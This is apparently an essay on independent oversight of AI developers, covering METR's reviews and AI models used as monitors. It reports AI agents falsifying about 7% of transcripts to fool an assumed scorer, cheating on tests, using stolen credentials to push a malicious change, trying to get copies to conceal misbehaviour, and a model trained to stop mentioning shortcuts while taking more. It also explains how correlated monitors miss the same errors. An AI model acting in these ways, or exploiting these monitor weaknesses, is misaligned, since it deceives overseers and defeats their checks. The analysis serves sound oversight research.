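
OpenAI's side of the case is known mainly from the reasons it gave the investigators. It was still conducting its own investigation, and its researchers made time to answer questions during a busy period. It had deactivated and encrypted the main model involved, so its own researchers could not use it either. OpenAI published a separate account, based partly on the inquiry, on the same day. The investigators had not seen that account beforehand and did not check its claims.

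A month later Cotra argued that publishing the evidence also lets outside scientists judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for an overly friendly one to pass as rigorous. She thought the Hugging Face report had got "pretty far" towards sharing its evidence fully, because a careful reader could interpret it about as well as she could. The report explained its methods, but the investigators did not share the prompts they gave the AI models that did much of the reading. Her argument holds for the evidence the investigators saw, but publishing more of it would not have helped readers judge the events that OpenAI had placed out of scope.

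### Findings against the companies

METR has also published findings that contradicted a company's claims, including some that the company could have blocked.

Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, who judged whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. In METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the evaluators identified several problems with the survey:

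- The lowest probability that employees could choose was "less than 50%", so the answers could not show that the chance was very low.
- The survey's title and opening told employees that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a danger threshold.
- Anthropic followed up with the five people whose first answers implied a higher risk, but not with the others.
- One of those five never directly answered the question, yet Anthropic reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold.

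METR also objected that AI could speed up research dangerously without fully automating it. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, but agreed that the risk was very low because METR's own tests suggested this and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any key field of research.

METR's criticism of Anthropic's reasoning was serious, but it did not threaten the company's product. A review that found the model too dangerous to sell would have been a harder test of Anthropic's willingness to let METR publish.

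Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it made no redactions. Because it had let METR say publicly throughout the process that a review was under way, a veto would have been conspicuous. METR published two versions. The updated one dropped the complaint about the miscounted answer, and a minor one, because METR expected Anthropic to correct its report. METR recommended the original, and readers can compare the two to see what the company's response changed.

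OpenAI had a similar power in June, when METR published its tests of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. METR disclosed this at the top and explained that both sides informally understood that the review was only for confidential information. METR did not change its conclusions or tone as a result of the review.

The approved post was unflattering. METR had caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on its tests more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same software. Counting cheating as failure, METR estimated that the model could complete tasks that take people about 11 hours in half of its attempts. Counting cheating as success raised the estimate to over 270 hours. METR considered neither number reliable. It also warned that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so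 the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

#### The November assessment

By the autumn, METR's staff were getting much deeper access to Anthropic, and the company no longer had a veto over its largest reviews but had far more to redact. From mid-August to late October, METR studied internal data on unreleased models and interviewed Anthropic's researchers. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR judged that the company was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR gave a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

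Anthropic may not have minded that headline. Some investors in its coming share sale would be pleased to hear that its models were improving faster, and Amodei had argued in September that AI was increasingly building its own successors.

A companion review is better evidence of independence. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) pointed out that the private version of the same document was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR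 agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra went further and thought, based on her colleagues' report, that Anthropic had crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to disclose the redactions and to describe how far its findings depended on the redacted evidence, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. The evaluators in the summer's pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring system did not have that freedom. Reuters reported that they had also not verified OpenAI's statement that it had repaired the flaws affecting its production safeguards.

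Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). "We redacted a lot," he wrote, and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that concerned METR.

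His second reason is a good one, since METR also worries about the pace of progress. Outsiders cannot tell whether a particular decision was made for safety or for commercial secrecy, but a regulator with confidential access could.

The missing evidence matters more because the people who saw it did not all interpret it the same way. METR's team had some disagreements, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, and the redactions limited how precisely it could report its estimates. METR acknowledged that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal.

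### What the admissions are worth

METR's admissions are evidence that its need for the companies' goodwill affected its work. Grace, the bank examiner who wanted to keep her morning conversations pleasant, had much the same motive, but METR told its readers about it. Those readers can assume that an evaluator with guaranteed access would have written somewhat harsher reports, although they can't tell how much harsher.

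Readers may trust METR less because of these footnotes, but other evaluators may face the same pressure without mentioning it. If only the evaluators who admit to softening a report lose credibility, the rest will learn to say nothing. But Moore and his colleagues warned that auditors who disclose a conflict of interest may become more biased, and an evaluator who has disclosed a pressure may similarly feel freer to give in to it.

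The terms of METR's agreements are a poor guide to how much its reports changed. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of Anthropic's August report under an earlier agreement that still included a veto. The table compares this review with METR's other 2026 work.

| Publication | What the company could do | What METR reported |
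|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's February report (May) | Veto or redact it | No redactions, and two complaints fewer in the updated version |
| Frontier Risk Report (May) | Redact its own information or leave | Few challenges to redactions, and some unflattering claims omitted |
| GPT-5.6 Sol post (June) | Refuse approval | No changes to conclusions or tone |
| Hugging Face inquiry (August) | Redact non-public information | Edits to structure, emphasis and tone |
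| Review of Anthropic's misalignment section (October) | Veto or redact it | No redactions, minor changes and the same conclusions |
| Assessment of research at Anthropic (November) | Redact non-public information | Most of the most informative evidence missing |

METR reported the fewest changes where the company had the most power to block publication. One likely reason is that those publications contained fewer secrets. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's own internal report, whereas the investigators at OpenAI read more than a thousand raw transcripts. Evaluators who face a veto may also soften their claims before the company sees a draft, and those changes would never appear in a list of edits.

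METR's unwelcome findings, such as GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and the miscounted survey answer, are the best evidence that the companies have not captured it. But those findings rested on fairly clear facts. Good relations with a company are more likely to affect a finding that could reasonably go either way.

Evaluators could make such changes easier to detect by giving an overseer the draft they wrote before the company commented on it. For OpenAI, the overseer might be the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, or a state attorney general who agreed to keep the draft confidential. Somebody would still have to judge each difference between the draft and the published report, because companies also correct real mistakes. The investigators at OpenAI, for instance, first thought a name recurring in the agents' messages referred to a stage in a joint project, and learned only on their third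 visit that it belonged to an agent.

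## AI models as monitors

The investigators at OpenAI had six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts, too many for people to read in that time, so they gave most of the reading to AI models. METR noted that many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. A token is a piece of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 100 hours to read a transcript of two million tokens, and about 65 working years to read 1,300 of that length.

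Companies that run AI agents use AI models to watch other AI models. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes one such system. According to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, some of the system's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while it works, and others read its actions. Both kinds can call in a dedicated response team.

### Who receives the alert

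An AI monitor reports directly to overseers if neither the agents it watches nor the people running them can block its alerts. A product team that is late with a launch has reasons to dismiss a warning about its agents. Alerts should therefore go to someone outside the team, much as a resident inspector's findings go to a regional office.

High volume also causes problems for the people who review alerts. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, ten of them harmful. The monitor flags nine of the ten, but it also wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless actions. The response team then gets about 1,000 false alarms a day along with the nine correct alerts. If it has time to examine 200 alerts picked at random, it can expect to find only about two of the nine.

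The company can cut the false alarms by raising the monitor's threshold for sending an alert. Whoever sets that threshold decides what the response team hears about, without deleting any messages. If the team running the agents sets it, they can restrict reporting as effectively as the neighbourhood heads in Indonesia did when they chose who received a comment form.

Some actions may never reach the monitor. The pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring found this kind of flaw. Redwood Research argues in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that a monitoring system is roughly as strong as its weakest point, so leaving even a small share of important activity unmonitored is risky when the agents are capable.

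### Monitors that resemble what they watch

A company that uses an AI monitor chooses it, writes its instructions and can switch it off, so a regulator should treat the monitor's reports as the company's own. The monitor does avoid some causes of capture, because the agents it watches do not choose it and it has no salary to protect or prospect of a job with them.

Inside the company, the main threat to a monitor's independence is its resemblance to the agent it monitors. The two may come from the same developer or have learned from much the same text. They may even be copies of one model, with identical weights (the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine how a model behaves).

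*Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) tested ten leading models as judges of code, computer use and agents that might leak information. The models rated an action more favourably when the conversation presented it as their own. The bias was strongest for actions they had just produced, and much weaker or absent for actions by other models or by people. A developer that tests its monitor only on other models' actions will therefore overestimate how well it monitors its own. An obvious precaution is to have a fresh copy of the model read the action in a separate conversation.

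A fresh copy still shares the original's mistakes, and so, to a lesser degree, do many other models. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how alike models' mistakes are. They had to allow for luck, because two accurate models agree often simply by both being right. If each answers 90% of questions correctly and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time, so they will match on 82% of questions by chance. An older formula corrects for this:

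(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models match on 91% of questions, the score is 0.09 ÷ 0.18, or 0.5. A score of 0 means they match no more often than expected by chance, and 1 means they always match. Goel and colleagues refined the formula to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to use the probability each model gave to each answer.

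Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions. The judges had no answer key, so each relied on what it knew, as a monitor usually must. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of the higher marks were deserved, because models that resemble an accurate judge tend to be accurate. When the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was smaller but remained for every judge, ranging from 0.35 to 0.65. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51% on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

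Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five bands by ability and compared each with models from other developers in its band. More capable models made more similar mistakes. The evidence is a correlation from multiple-choice tests, so it does not show what would happen if a developer deliberately made a monitor less similar.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another, with 349 models and about 12,000 questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, as did models with the same basic design. More accurate models also shared more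 mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

Models from different companies can be very similar. One Google model and one from the firm Writer gave the same answer on more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

When Kim and colleagues used models as judges, each judge overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. It underrated stronger models because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it would have got wrong itself. A monitor weaker than the agent it watches could similarly raise false alarms about work beyond its ability.

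### The analysis agents at OpenAI

Investigators in the Hugging Face inquiry tried this kind of monitoring on a real incident. Their analysis agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents in the attack. Almost all the other agents in the attack were instances of an internal research model.

The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages. METR reported that the investigators checked as much as they could by hand but had to defer substantially to the agents, because short excerpts made little sense without the surrounding text. Some mistakes went unnoticed for a while. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. METR thought that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but the investigation would not have been feasible without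 AI.

The investigators noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol would often "uncritically adopt the perspective" of the agent whose transcript it was reading, a bias that is harder to allow for than random errors. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project and described the change as harmless. The analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analysis agent reviewed the case and suggested that the first had, if anything, overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

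Maria, the bank examiner, spent months among the traders before she saw their limits as they did. But the analysis agents took on a viewpoint within a single reading, so rotating them would achieve nothing. The second reader's verdict is only one case, but it suggests that another copy of the same model is a weak check on the first.

The investigators also could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had deliberately misled them. They did not catch it lying, but were not confident they would have noticed if it had. The model had already cooperated with other agents in activity that its reasoning showed it knew was unwanted, and METR worried that reading about that cooperation might make further collusion more likely.

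#### Falsified transcripts

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, were false in places, showing an agent running one command when something else had happened. Every case the investigators found was a small and obvious test. Their search missed some cases they knew about, so the true share is probably higher, and more skilful falsification would have been harder to find.

As far as the investigators saw, the agents' reasoning was always about fooling an automated scorer, which they expected to read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. OpenAI had not set up any such check, but the agents still interfered with the record before anyone read it, as Chinese officials did with real air sensors.

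The models showed little tendency to alter their written reasoning, although a scorer with the whole transcript could have read that too. METR was not sure why. One explanation it offered is that OpenAI tries not to train its models on their reasoning, so they may never have learned to expect it to be graded.

### Punishing candour

Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts were ways of getting a high score without doing the task properly. No Google product used the resulting model.

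Over the run, language about shortcuts became 61% rarer in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures come from Google's safety report, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

If the signs in the solutions are a fair guide, the model took 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. Shortcuts it didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell from 89 to 80. An overseer who counted only how often the reasoning discussed shortcuts would have seen an improvement while the behaviour got worse.

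Google compared this run with a similar one done after Google had stopped exposing the reasoning. In the later run, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model in the earlier run to stop mentioning them. Two small runs cannot show how large the effect would be in a leading model.

Training strengthens whatever earns a better score. When the penalty depends on what a model writes, the model can avoid it by giving up shortcuts, or by taking them and leaving them out of its reasoning, which keeps the points they earned. A regulator who fined nuclear plants only for faults recorded in their own logbooks would create the same choice, and some plants would stop recording faults. The logbooks would then be useless even to an honest inspector, and the inspector's reports would become captured findings.

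Losing access to a model's written reasoning weakens monitoring because that reasoning has been unusually informative. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* reports that a monitor running on an older, weaker model was much better at catching cheating on programming tasks when it could read the reasoning than when it saw only actions and results.

Google's policy, as thezvi quotes it, is to avoid training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal. Google instead uses the alerts to repair training tasks that allow cheating. A developer could also examine the solution, without looking at the reasoning, and penalise any shortcut it finds. Redwood Research warns that even this may teach a model to misbehave in ways that are more likely to go undetected.

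Developers may expose a model's reasoning to the penalty even when they intend not to. Google did so by accident, and Redwood Research accuses Anthropic of repeated accidents of the same kind. Thezvi thinks that such pressure has so far been too weak to do meaningful damage, and that reasoning is becoming harder to monitor for other reasons. Models also differ in how well they can control what they write. According to Cheng, an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, could do this better than any current model, but nobody knew it at release because the test did not exist yet.

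An outside evaluator who can see how a company trains its models could check whether any training penalty applies to the models' reasoning, which a reader could not tell from the company's published monitoring results.

### Models that recognise a test

A model's reasoning is also where an overseer is most likely to discover that the model knows it is being tested. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it had access to the unedited reasoning, saw the model reasoning about the evaluation environment, and described it as having "substantial situational awareness". Thezvi reports that Gemini 4 Argon recognises tests much more often than earlier Gemini models, but that evidence is mixed on how much this changes its behaviour.

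A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test is like the American counties whose air was cleaner on monitored days. If a model's rate of misbehaviour in tests falls from 10% to 1% after more training, the model may have improved. Or it may now recognise nine tests out of ten, behave well in those and misbehave as often as before in the rest. In that case it still misbehaves 10% of the time in ordinary use.

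METR found the visible cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol somewhat reassuring, because if OpenAI's monitoring caught overt cheating and concealment, it would probably also have caught more dangerous tendencies. The incidents OpenAI had shared included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR said it could become more worried if a later model showed much less misbehaviour, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

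Taken too far, this argument would make every result alarming, even a low rate of misbehaviour. An overseer needs some way to tell real improvement from concealment. It can compare tests with records of ordinary use, where the model has less reason to suspect a test. It can also plant violations in the records to see whether the monitor reports them, as the restaurant owner did with her till, although the monitor may still miss kinds of misbehaviour that nobody thought to plant. METR pointed out that outsiders cannot settle the question by testing a model before release, because the evidence is in the company's internal systems.

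### Monitors from other developers

If a monitor shares blind spots with the agent it watches, the natural remedy is to add monitors from other companies and count their votes. To test how much this helps, Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families answer three sets of 1,000 reasoning questions. For each question, 100 people had already given answers.

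Kohli used a standard formula for the number of independent judges to which a panel is equivalent:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Here *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors, from 0 if their errors are unrelated to 1 if they always err on the same questions. On the first set *r* was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent judges (9 ÷ 4.1). Human annotators scored between 4 and 6 on the same measure. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, while nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. The panel's accuracy was 8 to 22 percentage points below what independent voting would have given, and more sophisticated ways of counting the votes closed at most 11% of that gap. The best single judge did about as well as the panel or better.

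Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, repeated the exercise with newer models, which had to choose the better of two answers. The table gives results for a general set of 400 pairs and a safety set of 300, and the correlations and panel sizes are for the general set. Open-weight models are models anyone can download and run.

| Panel | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Majority correct, general set | Majority correct, safety set |
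|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% | 69.0% |
| Three Google models | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% | 68.0% |
| Six leading and five open-weight models | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% | 71.3% |

On the general set, leading models from three rival companies were more accurate than the others, but their errors were so similar that three of them were equivalent to fewer than one and a half independent judges. Leading models from different companies made errors about as similar as those of models from the same company. The small open-weight models made far more errors, but these had an average correlation of only 0.07 with the leading models' errors.

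A weaker model can be the better second monitor if its errors are less correlated with the first monitor's. Suppose the first misses 10% of harmful actions. Adding a second leading model that also misses 10%, with an error correlation of 0.56, would leave about 6% that both miss. Adding a weaker model that misses 30%, with a correlation of 0.07, would leave about 4%. The weaker model would probably raise more false alarms, which is a problem when the response team is already overloaded. But a company can run it on its own computers, without sending its agents' transcripts to a rival.

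In all of these experiments, models picked or marked answers. None measured whether two monitors miss the same sabotage by an agent, so the correlations in real monitoring could be higher or lower.

### Human checks and protected records

People make a different mix of mistakes from models, so a human spot check is worth more than another vote from a similar model. But random spot checks can easily miss rare failures. If a team reads 300 randomly chosen actions that the monitor cleared and finds none harmful, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of cleared actions are harmful. If the monitor clears a million actions a day, thousands of them could still be harmful.

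Spot checks measure the monitors better than sending people only the cases on which the monitors disagree. Reviewing only disagreements takes less work, but people never see the harmful actions that all the monitors miss. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples, which people could label, to estimate how accurate each judge is and which mistakes the judges share. An overseer could then give less weight to agreement between monitors that tend to make the same mistakes.

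People reading excerpts also need enough context to understand them, which the investigators at OpenAI often lacked. A company could give its checkers a few complete transcripts, including some that the monitor rated as harmless, and compare their accounts with the monitor's. That would test for the kind of sympathy that GPT-5.6 Sol showed towards the agents it read about. A count of missed violations might not detect it.

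Neither people nor models can judge a record properly if the agent has changed it. In the OpenAI incident, agents could alter some logs in their own workspaces, but the investigators read separate transcripts and found no sign that any agent had edited them afterwards. They were a little less sure of the message board, because OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a day after agents were known to have administrator rights over the system that held it. They thought tampering unlikely but could not exclude it. If OpenAI had been copying each message as it arrived to a system that the agents could not write to, there would have been little reason to doubt the copy.

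Protected storage preserves records as they arrive, so it would not have prevented the 96 falsified transcripts, which already contained false entries. To catch such transcripts, a company needs a second record of what its computers actually ran, kept by a system that the agents cannot access, and someone outside the team running the agents to compare the two records.
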